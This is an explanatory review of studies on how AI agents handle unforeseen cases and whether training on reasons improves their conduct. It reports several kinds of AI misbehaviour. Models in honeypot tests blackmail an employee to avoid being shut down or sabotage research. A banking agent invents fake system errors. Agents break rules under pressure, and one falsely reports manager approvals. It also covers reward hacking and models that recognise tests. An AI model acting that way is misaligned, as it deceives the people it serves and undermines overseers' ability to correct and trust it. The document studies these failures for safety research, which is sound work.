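GPT-4o received only 50 explanations per scenario, averaging about 18 words each, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. It still came closer to people's answers with the explanations, which suggests that they helped. Gemini received 303 of each and did slightly better without the explanations. Only the GPT-4o results support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations are critical, and they cover just four or five scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the rest.

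On scenarios outside their training, the GPT-4o copies kept about 70% of the improvement. The researchers also tried all 720 ways of matching the models' answers on the six versions of a request with people's answers on those versions. No mismatched order gave a smaller gap than the correct one, so the copies had not simply learned to say yes more often. Gemini's gap was unexpectedly smaller on new scenarios than on those it had trained on. This may be because the new-scenario figure combines answers from several copies, which would average out their individual errors.

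This is good evidence of transfer to new subjects, such as from flour to airline tickets. But all ten scenarios have the same form, with a short policy, a single request and usually a sympathetic reason for it. The experiment doesn't test a long policy, a conversation or a customer who lies.

A shop also may not want a small gap between its agent's decisions and people's. About 27% of people refused the return of the torn shirt, so an agent that matched them perfectly would turn away roughly one in four customers with the same complaint. Accepting every such return would treat those customers alike, but the gap on that case would be about 27 points.

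### Rules that leave no honest reply

Rules can also conflict with each other in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent must always resolve the customer's request, never send anyone to another department and never discuss internal systems. It can follow all three rules until the order database goes down. Then it can't resolve the request, and it can't transfer the customer or explain the problem without breaking another rule.

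*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies such conflicts at the bank JPMorgan. In an earlier test, a user told a GPT-4o banking agent that its connection would be cut unless it disclosed some information. The agent replied with three invented error messages that included memory addresses. When the user offered a passcode instead, the agent went back to normal.

In the experiments that followed, the agent had to help a customer with billing, but the software blocked its access to the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's honest options one at a time, such as admitting it was an AI, citing a policy or taking back an earlier statement.

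| Conditions | Replies with invented system problems |
|---|---|
| Honest ways out still available | 0 of 360 |
| No billing data, and the agent must stay in character | 14 of 240 |
| All honest ways out blocked | 71 of 240 |

The last two rows come from eight 60-turn conversations, and the agent invented problems in six of them. In another run, the agent's prompt described only a screen with a loading symbol, but the agent told the customer that a hand-off between the customer records and the billing module was taking longer than expected.

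The agent used the correct billing figures when the researchers supplied them on the fifth turn, before it had invented anything, but ignored them when they were supplied on the fifteenth, after three invented replies. The researchers ran each condition only once, so this pattern needs to be replicated.

The set-up also pushed the agent to invent excuses. Each stage added to the previous stage's instructions, and two early stages allowed "plausible explanations" and hinted at what these might be. The agent invented no system problems until the researchers removed the honest alternatives, but the earlier instructions may have contributed after that. The count of zero for one intermediate stage is also lenient, since the agent cited "audit restrictions" that were not in its prompt. The study tested only GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

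At the middle level of pressure, the agents in four of the bank's five divisions invented problems, but the compliance agent did not. Its formal manner let it say, truthfully, that it was not authorised to comment. One possible remedy is to give every agent a similar sentence and state that no other rule overrides it. Rodríguez and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, having software check before each reply whether the agent can satisfy all its rules at once and pass the conversation to a person if it can't.

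### The case for strict rules

An agent that refuses to take back a torn shirt may still be well designed. Schauer argues that we may have to accept an occasional bad result to stop judges, officials or police officers from changing a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. Strict rules are also predictable. Customers can tell before they buy something whether they can return it, and two customers with the same request get the same answer.

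Strictness also protects against manipulation. Suppose the shop gains $30 in goodwill when it accepts a genuine claim that an item arrived damaged, and loses $60 when it accepts a false one. If it accepts 90 genuine claims and 10 false ones, it gains $2,100 overall. If people learn that it accepts every claim and the false ones rise to 60, it loses $900.

Models are not always strict. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes purchasing agents whose prompts included a legal requirement to buy from environmentally certified suppliers. Some agents ignored the requirement after a manager authorised an exception, or after a user mentioned a deadline or a budget. The effect varied between models. Most requests in the exceptions study relied on the circumstances alone, but in the purchasing study somebody with apparent authority pressed for the exception. That difference might explain why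 agents refuse a harmless exception in one study and allow an unlawful one in the other, but neither study tests this explanation.

Only the friend who set the $10 limit, not the agent, has the authority to waive it. Most participants gave food stamps to the family that was one dollar over the income limit, but a real welfare counsellor may have no legal power to do so. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better when exceptions have legal consequences or affect many other people. They also note that professionals may follow policies more closely than the members of the public in their survey.

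According to Hart, a fixed rule with a few easily stated exceptions suits conduct, such as killing, that we would judge in much the same way whatever the circumstances. Where circumstances vary too much, the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care" and leaves people to apply it, though a court can correct them. A shop could likewise have a fixed rule that refunds go only to the card used for payment, but let its agent use some judgement about the condition of returned goods.

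### Four ways to prepare for unforeseen cases

Builders can add more rules, state the purpose of each rule, rank the rules, or send difficult cases to a person. The table applies these designs to three cases: the torn shirt, the database failure that leaves the agent with no permitted reply, and the kettle its manufacturer recalled on day 45.

| Design | Torn shirt | Database failure | Recalled kettle |
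|---|---|---|---|
| More rules | Works once someone adds a rule | Works once someone adds a rule | Works once someone adds a rule |
| Stated purposes | Probably works | Little help | Depends on the purpose |
| Ranked rules | Little help | Works if honesty ranks high enough | Works only if another rule covers safety |
| A person decides | Works, with a delay | Works if the agent may hand over | Works if the agent notices the problem |

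Adding a rule fixes a known case, but it makes the policy longer, and the new rule can conflict with existing ones. A policy with 64 rules has 2,016 pairs that could conflict. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had the most difficulty with workflow rules, which specify what steps to take and when.

Writing the rules as code makes some faults easier to find, though inspecting the rules cannot reveal one that nobody thought to write. In an experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), programs that inspect rules without running them found every structural fault the researchers had planted. When language models reviewed code and prompts containing 64 rules, only two or three of ten attempts found a rule that could never apply.

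The shirt policy could state its purpose: "We accept returns only in original condition, so that we do not pay for damage customers cause." An agent could then see why a shirt that arrived torn is different. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a reusable prompt that guides a model through conflicts between a rule and its intent, as an alternative to fine-tuning. Builders can also include reasons in training, as Anthropic has done in experiments.

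A rule's purpose may not settle a new case. If a shop limits returns to 30 days so that it can resell the stock, that purpose doesn't clearly determine whether to accept a late return of a recalled kettle that nobody should sell. The agent may also lack a fact it needs to decide. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal to the agent and have the user's approval, but break company policy because of information the agent can't see. If the list of recalled products is in a system that the refund agent can't read, the builder has to give the agent access to it, because rewording the rules won't supply the missing information.

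Ranking an agent's rules can settle some conflicts between them. If honesty ranks above staying in character, the bank's agent can admit that it can't open the billing records. Ranking helps less when the size of a breach matters. If a spending limit always ranks above finishing the errand, the agent won't buy the friend's flour even when it would go over the limit by only one cent.

The agent can pass the case to a person with the authority to grant an exception and change the policy for later cases. At ten minutes each, the 800 or so unfamiliar tickets expected among the shop's next 10,000 would take about 133 hours of staff time. The shop could reduce this by letting the agent decide small refunds itself. The agent also has to recognise which cases to pass on, and MYCIN failed to do this with cholera.

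Even a person's correct decision can mislead an agent later. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), small models handled lists of refunds, some of which needed a manager's approval. After a properly approved refund, some models also released a similar one that had no approval. One model wrote in its closing summary that a manager had approved two refunds, of $2,150 and $2,400, when the manager had approved only one of them.

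Hart had noticed this difficulty with teaching by example. A boy who watches his father take off his hat in church has to work out whether to copy details such as which hand his father uses or where he puts the hat. The models seem to have copied the refund without the approval that justified it. A shop can guard against this by making its refund tool require an approval code that works for only one order.

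## Does teaching reasons carry further than teaching correct behaviour?

A builder can train the refund agent on the reasons for correct decisions as well as the decisions themselves, hoping it will apply those reasons to cases like the recalled kettle. GPT-4o's decisions about exceptions were closer to people's when its training included people's explanations, but the study tested only a few short scenarios. Safety training offers more evidence because developers need models to behave well in situations that nobody can list in advance.

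### Why Claude 4 models misbehaved

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that Kyle, an employee who is having an affair, is about to wipe it. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing the goal. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers a tempting chance to misbehave.

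In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training in other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation. Almost all of the safety data at the time consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They argue that in situations this data didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, its initial training on a vast body of text. That text includes many stories about dangerous AI, so the model treated the emails as the start of a drama and continued it.

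Renaming the AI gave some support to this account. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used other, randomly chosen names. Safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and a different name may have weakened the link to that character. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the problem.

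The researchers also broadened the training data by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety-training chats, leaving the user's requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but misconduct in the honeypots fell somewhat faster when training included these altered chats. The tools and instructions changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

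The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the misconduct. But the run they describe used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so we can't tell from it whether training on coding or other skills encourages blackmail.

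### Correct conduct with and without reasons

Training on examples of correct behaviour reduced misconduct only modestly in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the honeypots, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. Its average rate of misconduct in three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%.

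They then had the model write the transcripts with added instructions to be open about uncertainty, avoid deception, and argue against an unjust rule but leave the final decision to people. They removed these instructions before training. The model again refused to misbehave, but it discussed its ethical obligations at greater length. Training on the best version of these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3%.

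In another dataset, which was much less like the test, a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a limit, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests immediate automatic action only for small, reversible measures.

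| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with fuller ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with fuller ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

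The advice dataset worked as well as a set of near-copies 28 times its size. A similar dataset for the refund agent might contain conversations where shop clerks ask for advice on awkward returns. The agent would then have to apply that advice to its own decisions.

In these experiments, the reasons were part of the visible reply, and the researchers had switched off the separate reasoning the model does before answering. The plain near-copies also contained some reasons. In one, a model that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compared brief ethical reasoning with fuller ethical reasoning.

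In the last step of producing the advice, a fresh copy of Claude read the conversation and the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, then rewrote the reply to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left this step out, misconduct was 19%, close to the original 22%. When they left out an earlier step that improved the user's question, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full process.

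The advice format alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, since the same kind of conversation with first-draft replies barely helped. Rewriting the replies mattered, but it could have improved the reasons, the advice and the tone together. A cleaner test would keep the rewritten advice and remove only the explanation.

### Documents and stories

If the model falls back on expectations from pretraining, changing those expectations should change its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tried this by training a model on synthetic documents before teaching it to chat. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories in which an AI behaves well, often with narration of how it makes its decisions. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypot situations.

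Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is the rate for a model that received only general chat training, so it is not comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a smaller experiment, 14 million tokens of stories alone also reduced misconduct significantly. This is the best evidence for the pretraining account, because the researchers changed the text about AI that the model was trained on but not the later chat training.

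It is less clear which part of the stories helped. Many showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, but the researchers say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

### How near-copies can hide a fault

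A honeypot is useful as a sample of the many strange situations an agent might meet. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of dilemma, a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each, and a test covers three of them. Training on near-copies of those three could cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test to zero while the overall rate fell only to 19.4%. The developer could then no longer use the test to detect the remaining misbehaviour.

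Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. These models also differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. On a broader automated assessment, the version of Sonnet 4 trained on 3 million tokens of advice misbehaved less overall than the versions trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies.

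Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting round a model's refusals. A shop could likewise train its agent on broken-kettle tickets if the agent got only those wrong, but the shop would have to test it on other tickets to find out.

A model could also score well because it recognises the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Apollo, an independent evaluator, which could not rule out that this partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Keeping near-copies of the test prompts out of training does not remove the problem. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on such prompts, but *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the honeypots,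 so it could not have read about them, but it could still have noticed that the scenarios looked contrived.

### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a similar method on open models. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a developer wants a model to behave. The method has three steps:

1. Write a spec that gives the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
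2. Generate documents that discuss the spec, and train the model on them.
3. Fine-tune the model on chats that show the behaviour.

The first experiment used training data that fitted more than one rule, like the refund tickets in which every damaged item had a photo. The data consisted of chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could come from liking affordable things, liking American things, or taste in cheese alone. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same chats.

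The first copy then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. The explanation determined which of the possible rules the model learned. Training on the documents but not the cheese chats had a weaker effect.

The second experiment used honeypots in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. The chats were single exchanges, but the test involved tools and long records. The table shows average rates of misconduct.

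| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The advantage of the documents may disappear with enough chats. Li and colleagues varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding documents helped at every size, but with the most chats, Qwen3-32B's misconduct was close to zero with or without documents, provided the chats included written-out reasoning. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods. The results with few chats are more relevant to a team that has only a few hundred good examples.

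The training also made the models worse at difficult science questions. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, after testing the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released. The models may therefore have misbehaved less because they had become less capable. However, when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own answers to ordinary questions into the chat training, the model regained most of the lost ability and misconduct stayed low.

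### Are the reasons what helps?

Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules to compare giving reasons with adding detail. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training for all three.

Both longer specs reduced misconduct, so part of the benefit may come from more guidance of any kind. Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often the model reinterpreted its rules to justify a harmful action.

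| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules | Qwen3-32B reinterpreted its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

De la Fuente and Conmy used a simpler task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with boxed final answers, then asked it other questions, such as what gift to buy. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these other questions. When every training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

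They then replaced that sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, so a sentence that doesn't mention boxes produced about 62% of the gain. Other irrelevant sentences had less effect, and the lowest result was 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The original sentence is also closer to a statement of habit than to a reason. A model that writes "I always box my answer" will probably do so, which is much easier than working out what a principle requires in a new case.

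They came closer to the cleaner test with training data that gave advice on food, pets and pest control. In one version, the advice was justified by concern for animals. In another, the recommendations were the same but the reasons were ordinary practical ones. The model trained on the first version expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions. But the score measured how much concern the model expressed, which the first version had trained it to do, so the result is weak evidence that teaching the reason would improve a decision.

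A larger experiment found almost no benefit from teaching reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The first gave no reason for the rules. The second said that the model must follow them because the constitution assigns them. The third justified them by American interests; for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

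The three versions differed little on tests of misconduct and honesty. They also differed little after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues may come from the kind of reason given. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down distorts judgement, and a model can use that explanation to decide what to do when it learns that it will be replaced. Saying that honesty serves America gives a model little guidance about what honesty requires in an unfamiliar situation. Similarly, "we limit returns because it is our policy" would not help the refund agent with a recalled kettle, but "we never leave a customer with a dangerous product" might. This explanation is untested, because nobody has yet varied the usefulness of a reason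 while keeping everything else the same.

### Evidence from other developers

*Teaching Claude Why* is Anthropic's account of its own models. Anthropic's models also wrote the training data, and outsiders cannot repeat the training. In the experiments, the methods worked on mid-sized and small Claude models, in three honeypots and a broader assessment. It is unclear how much they contributed to the better behaviour of released models since Opus 4.5, because Anthropic changed other parts of the training at the same time. Li and colleagues used open models, but three of the five researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two projects are not independent.

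Google DeepMind researchers tried both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chats in which the model gave advice improved its behaviour in all four safety tests, even though the tests involved tools, long conversations or both, and the training chats involved neither. Training on documents helped in most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. These results from a rival company confirm that the advice method can work, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the team didn't compare the same chats with and without reasons.

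The team also found that a model can learn an unwanted habit from examples that each look sensible. They wrote chats in which the model asked for clarification when a request was unclear. After training on them, it asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A refund agent trained on carefully explained exceptions could similarly start treating every return as an exception.

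In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The documents explained why each AI had rejected the alternative. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But in tests with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

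Training on stories about good conduct and the reasons for it was therefore not enough in this case. The stories were not about the model's own principles, and OpenAI deliberately left out any later safety training. Li and colleagues also got much weaker results from documents without chats, so the missing chat training may explain the failure. OpenAI also did not control for whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

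Training a model on documents about a subject can also change what it says about that subject without changing what it learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test, for example by ending a program before the test can check it. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny hoped to prevent this wider misbehaviour by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws.

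The model came to defend this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat on coding tasks, it misbehaved more in other tests than a model trained without the documents. In a separate experiment, documents linking reward hacking to a style of moral reasoning had the intended effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. A refund agent may therefore state the purpose of a policy correctly and still fail to act on it.

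### When training continues or the policy changes

Ordinary training can undo what a model has learned about good conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy trained the released Qwen3-32B models further on harmless, unrelated examples. The model that had learned only from chats lost up to 88% of its improvement in the honeypots, while the one that had also learned from documents lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. A builder who regularly retrains an agent on new tickets would need to repeat the safety tests each time.

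Reasons learned in training can also go out of date when a shop changes its policies. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt. On principles that were absent from training, the five trained models beat ordinary prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. They also did better in finance and medicine, which the training had not covered. A shop could then change its principles by editing the prompt, but someone would still have to write one that applies to the recalled kettle.

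## Do the strongest current models still fail on unfamiliar cases?

Controlled studies of training mostly use small models, so they cannot show how the strongest models handle unfamiliar problems. By late 2026, AI agents had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, yet the best agents still failed about four in ten everyday errands. Novelty is one cause of such failures, but an overall score does not separate it from several other causes.

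### New results in mathematics and physics

Open problems are a good test of generalisation because there is no published solution for a model to reproduce. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several that AI agents have solved. For the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. Another problem concerns a grid whose links are open or closed at random. An endless connected cluster appears above a certain density of open links, and agents proved that there is none at exactly that density. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

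We can't infer how often agents fail from the proofs, because people hear about the problems that agents solve and rarely about the ones they try without success. A proof checker also rejects bad attempts easily, so agents can fail thousands of times before they succeed, while a refund agent usually gets one attempt per customer.

TheoPhysEval gives a success rate because the researchers chose the problems in advance. They collected 50 research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the specialists' solutions. Each agent had one run, and 49 out of 50 is consistent with a long-run success rate from about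 90% to just under 100%.

"Unpublished" means that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had made the answers public when they ran the test. The answers are also numbers or sequences that are hard to guess. A model therefore couldn't look an answer up and is unlikely to have remembered one. A leak is still possible, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

It also doesn't rule out a familiar method. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. For example, one problem concerns a black hole model in four dimensions, and a published paper works out a similar case in five. The solver has to find or recall the five-dimensional equations, adapt them and solve the new ones numerically, so the problem tests a variation on a known case rather than a wholly unfamiliar one.

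Other models made mistakes by following similar published cases too closely. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access. GPT-6 Astra avoided both errors. With web search, it failed only on a problem that asked for an equation producing a given curve. No model solved that problem, but the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the question, so the failure is weak evidence of a limit.

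### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly, with games that ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, designed to be unfamiliar. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games rely only on very basic concepts, so knowledge of history or programming conventions gives little direct help. To keep the games unfamiliar, ARC Prize bases official scores only on private ones, though it calls the set for commercial models semi-private because testing sends the games to the developer's servers.

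Scores rose quickly in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Some smaller models still fail almost completely, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82% in October.

Near-perfect scores also depend on the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. A second harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

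| Reasoning effort | Score with written notes only | Score with hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Both columns show the same model on the same set of games. The main problem in the middle column was that the model kept losing its earlier work, but a researcher who saw only that column might conclude that it could not cope with new rules.

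With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra also finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, so it did not succeed by trying everything. But every game is turn-based, behaves predictably and has a fixed goal. A developer could build thousands of similar games for training, which would make the format familiar even if each test game was new. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

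### Failures on ordinary work

To test agents on common requests, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by similarity and built the 100 tasks in *ShellBench* from the largest groups. In most tasks, the agent works in a folder of nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory, and has to meet every requirement to pass. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average over five harnesses, 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% all three times.

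*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on larger jobs. It gave them real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, asks questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

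| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Whole family right, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of the questions wrong every time and was inconsistent on very few others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on about 31% of questions, so it could often find the right answer, but not reliably.

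These percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, so the models' one-try scores are good even by human standards.

GPT-6 Astra took all five tests, and its scores do not fall as the tasks become stranger.

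| Test | What is new to the agent | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | The answer and some details of the problem | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and goal of each game | 99.9% in the better harness |
| Humanity's First Exam | The particular question | 96.8% on one try, 83.4% on whole families |
| ShellBench | The particular request and files | 62.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | The particular project | About 21% |

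The tests use different grading methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A physics answer is marked right or wrong as a whole, while a typical ShellBench task has seven or eight separate requirements. Even so, the low scores at the bottom of the table would be hard to explain by novelty alone.

### Other reasons for failure

Strict grading accounts for part of the ShellBench result. In one task, the agent must recommend a restaurant for a group and name the files that support its choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but 518 attempts failed only because it did not name all the required files. More generally, an agent that met each of eight requirements 94% of the time would meet all eight in only 61% of tasks if its errors were independent. The grader, a language model, also makes mistakes. When people regraded a sample of its decisions, they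 disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes.

Missing information can have a much larger effect. In *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find and fix a bug in each of 200 web applications, knowing only which part of the product to check. The best of 15 agents succeeded 59.0% of the time. When five of the agents also got a description of each bug, their success rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to about 96%.

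The agents could have found the missing information, since they had the running application and a browser. But they often never tried the steps that would expose the bug, or saw the bug and didn't recognise it. In one application, a shared project board failed to appear in a colleague's sidebar. Claude Opus 5 saw the empty sidebar and decided it was intended, because the existing tests expected it. The refund agent's problem with a recalled kettle could be worse, because if the shop has never decided how to handle recalls, even a very capable model couldn't find its policy by searching.

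Perception was the main cause of failure on Humanity's First Exam. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models tested, classified the wrong answers from all of them and attributed 73% to misreading an image, usually by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon, also one of the 18, repeated the classification and attributed 72% to this. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high barely helped on visual questions, where its whole-family score rose from 66.8% to 69.9%, but on mathematical and rule-following questions the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. An image can also be unfamiliar to a model, so some perception failures may also be failures on unfamiliar cases. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and the models had little trouble with the other three, but nobody has shown what made that variant harder.

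Agents fail more often on long tasks, even if every step is familiar. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its errors, will complete 90% of tasks with ten steps but only 37% of those with a hundred. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found that failures compound as tasks get longer and that success on separate parts does not reliably lead to success on the whole. Compounding errors probably cause some of the failures on freelance projects, but the Remote Labor Index score does not separate them from other causes.

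Some failures do seem to come from an unfamiliar change. In 8% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. People can make such mistakes too. When asked about a treaty for an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

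### Wide coverage or general methods

One explanation for the strongest models' success is that they do well on tasks similar to those they trained on, and their training is now so broad that few tasks are unlike anything in it. Another explanation is that they have learned general methods, such as testing a guess or breaking a problem into parts, and can combine them in ways that appear nowhere in their training.

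If wide coverage is the explanation, accuracy should fall as tasks get further from the training data, even if they get no harder for people. Errors should also resemble the right answers to more familiar problems. The unadapted five-dimensional formulas and the textbook answers to altered riddles fit this prediction. The small effect of web access in TheoPhysEval fits too, and Chandra and colleagues take it as a sign that models have memorised much of the physics literature. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, so whatever it had learned for the first hardly helped with the second.

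The low scores on everyday work are less of a problem for this view than they seem, because a task that is common in life may be rare in training data. Physicists publish detailed calculations, but few people publish a folder of contradictory emails and a record of how they sorted it out.

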